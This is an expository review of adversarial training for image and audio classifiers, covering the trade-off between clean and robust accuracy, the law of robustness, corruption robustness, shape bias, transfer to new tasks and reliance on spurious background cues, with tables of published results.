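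Natural error and boundary error could both be zero, so the equation alone does not force a trade-off. They conflict only if a boundary that separates the classes correctly has to pass close to many images. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example where inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary error, but it is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Whether the two errors conflict on real images therefore depends on how far apart the classes are.

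### Are real classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212. A classifier can be both accurate and robust on two images of different classes only if they are more than 2ε apart, because an attacker could move each of them by ε towards the other. For the usual budget of ε = 0.031, 2ε is 0.062, less than a third of the smallest measured distance. Distances from test images to training images were slightly larger.

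The same held for MNIST and a subset of ImageNet. It held by a smaller margin for SVHN, a set of house-number images, where the smallest distance was 0.094 after Yang and colleagues removed three duplicate or very noisy examples.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust when classes are separated in this way. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. Altering it by up to r leaves it within r of the cats and at least r from every other class, so cat is still the nearest class, except for a possible tie when the change is exactly r. They conclude from this that the trade-off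 is a fault of current training methods and not inherent in the data.

The proof is sound, but the measurements support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to. The classifier in the proof depends on every possible image of each class, whereas the measurements cover only the images in the data sets. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' invented task would easily pass the same test. With 10,000 random features, any two inputs differ by a lot in at least one of them. Among 50,000 sampled inputs, the closest two from opposite classes would be roughly 4 apart, while a budget of 0.06 requires only 0.12. No classifier can be both accurate and robust on that task, so wide gaps between sampled images don't rule out an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee perfect accuracy over the whole distribution, though they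 expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets they measured.

People label photographs well and don't notice the adversarial alterations, which is a separate reason to think that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

Even if such a classifier exists, training may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial tasks. In each task, one fragile feature always reveals the label, so a simple linear classifier reaches 100% clean accuracy. The robust features also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that differs from task to task. A classifier that used this rule would reach 100% robust accuracy, but the rule can't be worked out from a training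 sample. Every learning algorithm therefore ends up with less than 51% robust accuracy on average, barely better than guessing between two classes. So Yang and colleagues could be right that the ideal classifier exists, and classifiers learned from examples might still lose clean accuracy.

### Too little data

If the accuracy loss comes from a failure of learning, more training examples might remove it. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training, TRADES and a related method that uses unlabelled images all left large gaps between training and test accuracy, on both clean and attacked images. Adding dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, to TRADES or the unlabelled-image method narrowed the gaps and raised both clean and robust test accuracy. Because reducing overfitting helped these models, more data would probably help them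 too.

The leading entries on RobustBench in 2021 show the same pattern. Croce and colleagues list a WideResNet-70-16, trained with extra images, that had 92.23% clean and 66.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A deeper network from the same paper as that model, trained with a million synthetic images but no extra real ones, had 88.50% and 64.64%. Extra images would also help a standard model, but one that is already 95% accurate can gain at most five points, so additional data can narrow the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarially trained models.

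An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues complicates the explanation that accuracy falls because of a shortage of data. They trained standard and robust models on training sets of different sizes. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. A small set has too few examples to show which differences between images matter, and adversarial training helps by teaching the model that small changes don't affect the label. The benefit shrank as they added examples, and with the full training sets the robust models had lower clean accuracy than the standard ones. If a shortage of data were the main cause of the lost accuracy, the loss should have been largest for the smallest sets.

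Both findings can be true if the shortage mainly limits robust accuracy. In adversarial training, a model has to learn the right answer for a whole region around each image, which takes more examples than learning it for the image alone. But Sanyal and colleagues' robust models misclassified up to 14% of their own clean training images, and overfitting cannot explain those errors.

### Too little capacity

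A model that fails to fit its training data may be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting it at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest amount by which the output can change per unit of change in the input. A small L protects against attacks, because a small alteration can't move the output far. For n training examples with d input values each and a model with p parameters, and leaving out factors for label noise and logarithms, their law is

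L ≥ roughly √(nd/p).

For CIFAR-10's training images, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A model with ten million parameters that fits the data closely would need an L of around 4 or more. Reducing L to around 1 would require about 154 million parameters.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose each of the n labels is +1 or −1 at random. In high dimensions, and for the kinds of data the theorem covers, a function with a small L has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match a mixture of positive and negative labels. The probability that it matches all n is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L², which is the law rearranged.

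Bubeck and Sellke applied their law to real data in a discussion they call highly speculative. Because the images in a data set vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with a smaller effective dimension. They estimated that a robust model would need one to ten million parameters for MNIST. In earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million, which is within that range. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggested that good robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were about a hundred times too small.

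The ImageNet estimate is very loose. It assumes 14 million images, but the usual training set has about 1.2 million, which alone cuts the required number of parameters by a factor of ten. It also assumes an effective dimension of around 2,000, while Bubeck and Sellke themselves cite an estimate of 40, though they warn that such estimates may not suit their theorem. With 1.2 million images and a dimension of 40, the law would require only about 50 million parameters, fewer than many existing networks have.

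The law also depends on its assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without this assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which reviews this line of theory, gives the remaining bound on L as n^(1/d). This is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so the bound rules out almost nothing in high dimensions.

Direct comparisons of small and large networks don't settle whether larger networks lose less accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied the same adversarial training to two networks on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 reached 82.92% clean accuracy and the much larger WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.49%. *VanillaBench* lists 93.02% and 96.0% for the two networks with standard training, so the loss shrinks from 10.1 to 8.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the larger network seems to lose more. WideResNet-28-10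 falls about 21 points, from 80.75% to 59.95%, while PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, falls about 16, from 72.92% to 57.26%. Neither comparison is precise, because the baselines come from different sources and the PreActResNet-18 figure includes an extra averaging step. Still, they suggest that moderately larger networks won't eliminate the loss.

### Mislabelled and rare images

The law of robustness applies only to models that fit some of the noise in their training labels. It would not apply to a small model that left the noisy labels unfitted, and Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training produces this behavior to some extent. In CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they identified mislabeled images whose wrong labels standard models had learned but robust models had not.

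A wrong label makes robustness harder to achieve because a model that learns it must assign the wrong class to a small region around the image. Suppose someone has labelled a picture of a cat as a dog. If the model learns the label, an attacker can make it classify any similar cat picture as a dog by moving that picture into the region. During adversarial training, these attacks succeed and raise the loss on the similar pictures. Ignoring the wrong label may then give a lower total loss than learning it.

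Sanyal and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images. A standard network learned every label. An adversarially trained network of the same kind got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which had random labels. Adversarial training therefore discouraged memorisation, but the network still learned about eight in nine of the random labels.

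Failing to learn wrong labels should not hurt accuracy on test images. The loss of clean accuracy comes from rare images with correct labels, such as an unusual breed of cat that appears only once or twice in the training set. Such an image is hard for the model to distinguish from a mislabelled one. A standard model memorises it and then recognises similar images in the test set, while a robust model may do neither. In CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of near-identical training and test images where a robust model misclassified both and a standard model got both right.

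They also measured self-influence, which is how much more likely a model is to classify a training image correctly when it has trained on that image than when it has not. A high value means the other images don't help and the model has to memorise this one. In CIFAR-10, the training images that only the robust model got wrong had higher self-influence than average for their class.

Unlike a shortage of data, this explanation is consistent with the poorer fit on training images. It is most convincing for small budgets. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the robust model misclassified under 3% of its training images, and it's plausible that most of these were odd or mislabelled. With a budget of 1.0 it misclassified 14%, which is too many to call rare (about 7,000 of 50,000 training images if the data set was CIFAR-10). At large budgets, the model probably also stops using fragile features that help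 with ordinary images, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task, or runs short of capacity. Sanyal and colleagues claim only that memorisation is partly responsible for the loss.

### What newer methods have recovered

According to *VanillaBench*, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models on RobustBench rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The best standard model improved by only about 3.5 points in the same period. However, much of the robust models' progress may come from better architectures, which also make standard models more accurate. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has one of the smallest losses in clean accuracy. It combines a robust classifier with a standard one and reaches about 95.2%. This is a sensible way to limit the loss, but the comparison is no longer between models of the same size.

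For a fixed architecture, methods that try to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy bring small gains. Wang and colleagues compiled results for nine such methods from 2020 to 2025, all using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and most raise one kind of accuracy but lower the other. Plain adversarial training has 56.56% clean accuracy and 25.02% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. MAIL (2021) has the highest clean accuracy of the nine at 60.74%, but its robust accuracy is only 22.44%. ADR (2024) has the highest robust accuracy at 26.42%, with almost the same clean accuracy as plain adversarial training.

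Wang and colleagues found that at least part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training can be avoided with little effect on robustness. They selected the CIFAR-10 training images that a model classified correctly but that an attacker could flip with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. When they trained with much weaker attacks on these images alone, robustness hardly changed and clean accuracy could improve. Weakening the attacks on the remaining images greatly reduced robustness. Full-strength attacks on images already close to the decision boundary apparently complicate the boundary without making the model more robust.

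The accuracy recovered this way is modest so far. RAAT weakens the attacks on such images and adds a penalty that makes the model's output change more evenly between altered versions of the same image. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs. A ResNet-18 with standard training reaches about 93% clean accuracy, so RAAT recovered less than a tenth of the loss. For WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy barely changed, from 87.49% to 87.54%.

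## Does it help on corrupted images, new styles and new tasks?

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on images similar to those in the training set. Its effect on the other images a model receives in use depends on how they differ from the training images. Noise, blur or fog may degrade the new images, or they may come from a new source or have an unfamiliar style, such as sketches. Someone may also retrain the finished model for a new task with different labels.

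### Noise, blur and weather

CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include several types of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. ImageNet-C applies the same 15 corruptions to ImageNet.

Many earlier studies concluded that adversarial training doesn't help against such corruptions, but they used public models without adjusting the perturbation budget. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained their own ResNet-18 networks with a range of budgets, most of them much smaller than usual. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. As a control, they trained the same network with Gaussian noise, a random change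 to every pixel value, added to either all the training images or half of each batch. For each method, they kept the setting with the highest accuracy on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, corrupted (%) | ImageNet-100, clean (%) | ImageNet-100, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
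| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Noise on all images | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |

On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Corrupted accuracy as a fraction of clean accuracy also rose, from 0.78 to 0.89. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, gained 9.9 points on corrupted images, from 75.6% to 85.5%. On ImageNet-100, the gains of 0.2 and 0.9 points are too small to mean much without repeated runs.

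The gain depends heavily on the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 82.7%. With the usual 8/255, it was 73.8%, slightly below the standard model's. Hesse and colleagues used public models, whose budgets are usually chosen for resisting attacks, and this may be why corruption robustness fell in 10 of their 11 ImageNet pairs.

Kireev and colleagues also report accuracy on each corruption for a series of ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10:

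| Budget ε (ℓ2) | All 15 (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Glass blur (%) | JPEG (%) | Fog (%) | Contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 74.6 | 47.1 | 56.6 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 90.2 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.0 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 76.7 | 81.5 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

Average accuracy rises and then falls as the budget grows, but accuracy on fog and altered contrast falls steadily from the smallest budget onwards. Lower clean accuracy can't explain the whole drop. As the budget rose from 0 to 1.0, accuracy on fog dropped by 34 points, whereas clean accuracy in Sanyal and colleagues' similar series dropped by 14.

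### Adversarial examples against random noise

Adversarial training did better than adding noise to every training image but worse than adding it to half of them. This test favours the noise-trained models, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions and two others, shot noise and impulse noise, resemble it. Averaged over the other 12 corruptions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 80.1% for the standard model, 79.4% for noise on all images, 83.9% for noise on half the images and 83.8% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Adversarial training is therefore level with the better form of noise training on corruptions that resemble neither method's training images, and both gain less than four points over the standard model. About two-thirds of the overall gain from adversarial training comes from the three types of noise.

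In this comparison, random noise protects against corruptions about as well as adversarial examples do. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a method based on random noise left a model with almost no robust accuracy. This suggests that protection against corruptions does not require much robustness to attacks.

The two noise controls differ because random noise in high dimensions has a nearly fixed length. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values, its Euclidean length is nearly always close to 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. A model trained only on such noisy images is therefore almost never trained on images much closer to the originals. Kireev and colleagues found that such a model's loss was lowest near the noise level used in training and rose with weaker or stronger noise. Including clean images in each batch largely corrected this.

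Adversarial training avoids the problem because a low worst-case loss limits the loss everywhere within the budget. But this does not explain why it helps outside the budget, and most of the corruptions are far outside it. The best ℓ2 budget was 0.1, while medium-severity Gaussian noise changes an image by about 4.3. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the nearest decision boundary further from an image also tends to increase the distance to the boundary in random directions. They also tried penalising large input gradients directly, which for very small perturbations should have much the same effect as adversarial or noise training. This raised accuracy on corrupted images only to about 78%, so a smaller gradient at the original image accounts for less than half of the gain.

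If a model only needs to withstand corruptions, there are better options than adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary image edits, reached 86.6% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and kept clean accuracy at 95.0%. On corrupted ImageNet-100 images it reached 52.3%, compared with 48.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Combining AugMix with a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's inner layers raised accuracy on corrupted images to 88.5% for CIFAR-10 and 54.8% for ImageNet-100.

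### Why noise and fog have opposite effects

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the pattern by the level of detail that a corruption affects. The Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry broad areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves change within a few pixels and carry fine texture and sharp edges. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies. Noise alters all frequencies equally, but photographs have little high-frequency content, so noise affects fine detail most. Many kinds of blur remove fine detail.

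According to this account, adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to high frequencies and more dependent on low ones. To test this, Yin and colleagues added a wave pattern of a single frequency and fixed strength to CIFAR-10 images, and measured each model's error rate at every frequency. The standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained model and one trained on Gaussian noise made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the lowest ones. With stronger noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard model had less than half the error rate of either of the others.

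They also produced the same pattern without adversarial examples or noise, by filtering out high frequencies before the images reached the network. The filtered model did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast. Ignoring fine detail is therefore enough to produce both the gains and the losses.

The account also fits the explanation that robust models lose clean accuracy because they don't use fragile but useful features. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on images that contained only high frequencies. The models classified more than half of these images correctly, even though the images look almost blank to people, so a model that doesn't use high-frequency detail loses information about the label.

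In one experiment that does not fit this pattern, Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but did worse on actual fog, with accuracy on the heaviest fog falling from 74.3% to 46.3%. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, point out that natural images consist mainly of low frequencies, so random changes there destroy the normal structure of the image. Fog also reduces the contrast between objects and their surroundings, which added noise doesn't do. A model that has learned to ignore small differences, whatever their frequency, may struggle with fog for that reason too.

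### New sources

Croce and colleagues tested the RobustBench models on three variants of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted versions of the original test images, CIFAR-10.1 contains newly collected images of the same ten classes, and CINIC-10 includes images from a different source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have both higher accuracy and higher robust accuracy on all three sets.

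The correlation mainly shows that progress among robust models carries over to other images of the same objects. It doesn't show that adversarial training helps with new sources, because the collection mixes architectures and training data. Croce and colleagues note that clean accuracy often rises with robust accuracy.

Croce and colleagues report that their ImageNet conclusions broadly agree with those of *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020), a study of many models. But according to Kireev and colleagues, Taori and colleagues also observed that gains on artificial corruptions do not necessarily carry over to natural changes in the data.

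Results from the matched networks that Kireev and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100 support that warning. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the standard model and both adversarially trained models all scored 33.2%. On ImageNet-A, which contains difficult natural photographs, the standard model scored 5.9%, the ℓ∞-trained model 5.0% and the ℓ2-trained model 5.5%. Clean accuracy was nearly the same in all three models, so the choice between absolute and relative scores makes little difference. At these small budgets, adversarial training had little effect on either score.

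### From texture to shape

Standard image networks rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. In Hesse and colleagues' pairs, shape bias was much higher after adversarial training. If the model has learned to recognise shapes, it should also improve on sketches, which have outlines but little natural texture.

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) tested this with public ImageNet models. The test images belong to 16 broad classes, and people had classified the same images in a laboratory. The adversarially trained models in the table were trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The column for conflicting cues covers the mixed images used to measure shape bias, but counts shape matches as a share of all answers. In "stylised" images, textures from paintings replace the original textures.

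| Model and training | Conflicting cues (%) | Silhouettes (%) | Sketches (%) | Stylised (%) | Altered contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 19.6 | 41.9 | 59.0 | 36.0 | 71.9 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 42.3 | 56.9 | 50.9 | 40.6 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.4 | 48.1 | 61.3 | 34.4 | 83.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 43.1 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 43.3 | 29.3 |
| WideResNet-50-2, standard | 18.3 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
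| WideResNet-50-2, adversarial | 44.9 | 63.8 | 61.9 | 46.6 | 33.1 |
| XCiT-S12 (Transformer), standard | 25.6 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 57.8 | 98.9 |
| XCiT-S12, adversarial | 46.8 | 63.8 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| People | 77.6 | 75.3 | 91.6 | 47.1 | 66.1 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the share of shape answers and raised accuracy on silhouettes in all four networks. But accuracy on sketches did not rise in any of them, and in ResNet-18 it fell by eight points. The networks did shift towards shape, but more narrowly than the word "shape" suggests. A silhouette preserves the large outline of an object, whereas a sketch consists of thin lines, and robust models may be insensitive to these as they are to other fine detail.

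Gavrikov and colleagues explain the shift in terms of spatial frequency. Texture is mostly fine, high-frequency detail, while shape depends on low frequencies, so a model that stops using fine detail has to rely on shape. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain everything. For example, adversarial training raised accuracy on stylised pictures in the convolutional networks but lowered it in the Transformer. The two Transformer models come from different research groups, so different training recipes may have contributed.

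Their results also conflict with the earlier CIFAR-10 findings, in which adversarial training helped most against noise. On images with added random noise, adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 38.0% to 26.3%. Gavrikov and colleagues propose that adversarial training harms accuracy on images whose mix of frequencies differs greatly from that of the training images. This would account for the fall with noise, but not for the large gains on CIFAR-10-C. The studies differ in data set, budget and type of noise, any of which could explain the conflict. The loss on altered contrast is more consistent, since it appears in every network, and it is the largest change in the table.

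Relative scores can overstate the gain on sketches when they divide by accuracy on a different task. ResNet-50's sketch accuracy barely changed, but its clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% to 63.9%, so the ratio of the two rose from 0.81 to 0.95. However, ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the sketch test has only 16. A fairer divisor is accuracy on the colour and greyscale photographs in the same 16-class test, which fell from 97.2% to 91.3%. With this divisor, ResNet-50's relative score rises only from 0.63 to 0.66, and ResNet-18's falls slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60.

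### Bird recordings

The clearest gains on natural data are on sound recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify bird species from recordings that mostly feature a single bird close to the microphone, then tested them on recordings from microphones left in the field, where several species may call at once over wind and other noise. The networks receive each recording as a spectrogram, an image of each pitch's strength over time, so the attack can alter it as it would a photograph.

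Heinrich and colleagues used two networks with the same ConvNeXt-B core. One has an ordinary final layer, and the other, AudioProtoPNet, compares a recording with learned examples of each species. The score is the mean average precision over species, which reaches its maximum of 1 when, for every species, the network ranks all recordings that contain it above all those that do not. They chose the perturbation budget on one set of field recordings and then tested on seven other sets.

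| Test set | ConvNeXt, standard | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, standard | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| NES | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| UHH | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HSN | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| NBP | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SSW | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SNE | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

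The scores rose or stayed the same in 13 of the 14 comparisons. PER, which has a lot of background noise and overlapping calls, had one of the largest gains, while NBP, where the standard models already did well, hardly changed. Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how far each test set differs from its training recordings. Gains tended to be larger where the difference was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was 0.75 for a variant of adversarial training that attacks the network's internal representation instead of its answers. With only seven test sets, neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

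It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the altered recordings, because the training method, a version of TRADES, also perturbed the network's weights. The standard models had neither kind of perturbation. A control with perturbed weights alone, or with random noise in the spectrograms, would help separate these effects. All the tests used field recordings, so they do not show whether the models got worse on recordings like those in the training set. This hardly matters for monitoring birds in the field, which depends on performance on field recordings.

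### New tasks

When a task has too little data to train a network from scratch, developers often adapt an ImageNet model. In fixed-feature transfer, they freeze the network and train only a new final layer on its features. In full-network transfer, they continue training all the weights on the new task. Standard models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better. Adversarial training usually lowers that accuracy, so one might expect it to make transfer worse.

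Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite. Their robust models generally matched or beat the standard ones when adapted to new tasks. They trained four ResNet-family networks on ImageNet with a range of ℓ2 budgets, then adapted them to 12 other labelled image datasets, including aircraft, food and pets. Within each architecture, they compared the standard model with the best robust one. They chose the budget on one set of runs and measured accuracy on another, so that a lucky run wouldn't inflate the robust model's score.

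Their summary compares the best standard and robust models, which may differ in architecture. With fixed features, the robust models were ahead on all 12 tasks, by 5.2 points on average. The lead was 21.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 14.2 on CIFAR-10, but averaged only 2.7 on the other ten tasks. With full-network transfer, the average lead shrank to about 0.8 points, and the standard models were slightly ahead on two tasks. Robust networks were also better starting points for systems that locate objects in photographs, although that comparison was between one standard network and the best of several robust ones.

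The large gains on the two CIFAR sets are probably related to image size. Salman and colleagues enlarged the small CIFAR images to the size of ImageNet images, which leaves them with little fine detail. The best budgets for these sets were 3.0 and 1.0, about ten times larger than for most of the others. When they shrank the images of all 12 sets to 32 × 32 pixels and then enlarged them, accuracy varied with the budget in much the same way on every set. Features that don't depend on fine detail therefore seem to suit images that lack it, and part of the apparent benefit for new tasks is limited to low-resolution images.

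One robust network with 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 after transfer, while a standard network with a similar ImageNet accuracy, 65.3%, reached 95.9%. The architectures differ, so a better design could account for some of the gap. Comparing networks with the same architecture rules out that explanation, but their ImageNet accuracies then differ. In one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.1% to 97.3%. Two others showed the same pattern, with CIFAR-10 gains of 1.1 and 0.4 points.

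Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer but trade off against each other during training. Among robust models with the same budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, and the relationship was closer than among standard models. Recovering some of the clean accuracy that robust models lose should therefore improve transfer further. Wider networks may also help, since transfer accuracy kept rising with width for the robust models but levelled off or fell for the standard ones.

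## Does it make models rely more on misleading cues?

A classifier can fail when fog, noise or an unfamiliar style changes how an object looks. It can also fail on a clear photograph of a familiar object in an unusual place. Most photographs of camels show sand, so a classifier may learn to recognise camels partly by the sand. The camel's shape is a core feature, one that determines the correct label. The sand is a spurious cue, one that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Using the sand raises accuracy as long as new photographs also show camels on sand, but causes mistakes when a camel stands on grass.

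Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training often makes models rely more on spurious cues, even though it teaches them to ignore fragile features. According to their theory, this happens with training against ℓ2 attacks and ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. Training against ℓ∞ attacks increases the reliance only when the spurious cue has a larger scale than the core feature.

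### Why an attack can make a cue worth using

Suppose the label is +1 or −1, the core feature equals the label, and the spurious cue equals the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A linear model predicts the label with a weighted sum of the two features, and its loss is the squared error. Without an attack, a model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and ignores the cue makes no errors. If a model gives each feature a weight of 0.5, its error is half the cue's noise and its average loss is 0.0025. Ordinary training therefore favours the core feature.

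Under an ℓ2 attack, the attacker can shift the prediction by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If ε = 0.5 and all the weight is on the core feature, the length is 1, the shift is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. With a weight of 0.5 on the core feature and 0.5 on the cue, the length is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The shift falls to 0.35, and the loss is about 0.16 including the noise. Adversarial training now favours a model that uses the cue, because splitting the weight shortens the vector and so reduces the shift.

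An ℓ∞ attacker can move both features by 0.5 at once, so the shift in the model's output depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both models. Splitting the weight between the features therefore doesn't reduce the shift, and it adds noise that raises the loss from 0.25 to about 0.29, so the model relies only on the core feature.

The result changes if the cue's values, including the noise, are three times larger. The model then needs only a third of the weight to get the same contribution from the cue, and a smaller weight gives the attacker less to exploit:

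| What the prediction uses | No attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ∞ attack, cue three times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half core, half cue | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Cue only | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

In the last column, the model does best by ignoring the core feature. If the cue reverses at test time, so that it points to −1 when the label is +1, this model is almost always wrong. The half-and-half model's prediction averages zero, so it does no better than guessing. The model that uses only the core feature is unaffected.

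Moayeri and colleagues proved a general version for linear regression with normally distributed data. Write σ for the typical size of the model's error on clean data and ‖w‖ for the length of its weight vector, measured in whichever norm matches the attack. Then

adversarial loss = (1 − 2/π) σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖w‖)².

As ε grows, keeping the weight norm small becomes more important than keeping the clean error low. For ℓ1 attacks, this norm is the size of the largest weight, so with a large enough budget the best model weights all features about equally. If four of ten features are core, the six spurious ones then get 60% of the squared weight.

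The theory assumes that core features and cues occupy separate parts of the input. This is reasonably accurate when the cue is the background, but not when it is the colour of the object itself. The theory also describes the model with the lowest possible adversarial loss, which training on a limited sample may not find.

### Twenty robust networks and their backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether image classifiers behave this way, using networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet for their study of transfer. They compared each of 20 adversarially trained models with a standard model of the same architecture. The 20 models covered ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each trained with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

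One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects from nine broad classes onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other from an image of a random class. The gap in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a model depends on a matching background. This gap was larger than the standard model's in nine of the ten ℓ2-trained models, but in only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones, as one would expect if ℓ∞ training had no effect. With mismatched backgrounds, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

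Another test, Waterbirds, uses images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of land birds and water birds appear on the matching background, while in the test set only half do. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained a new final layer to tell the two kinds of bird apart. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the standard model did. On both tests, dependence on backgrounds grew almost steadily with the budget.

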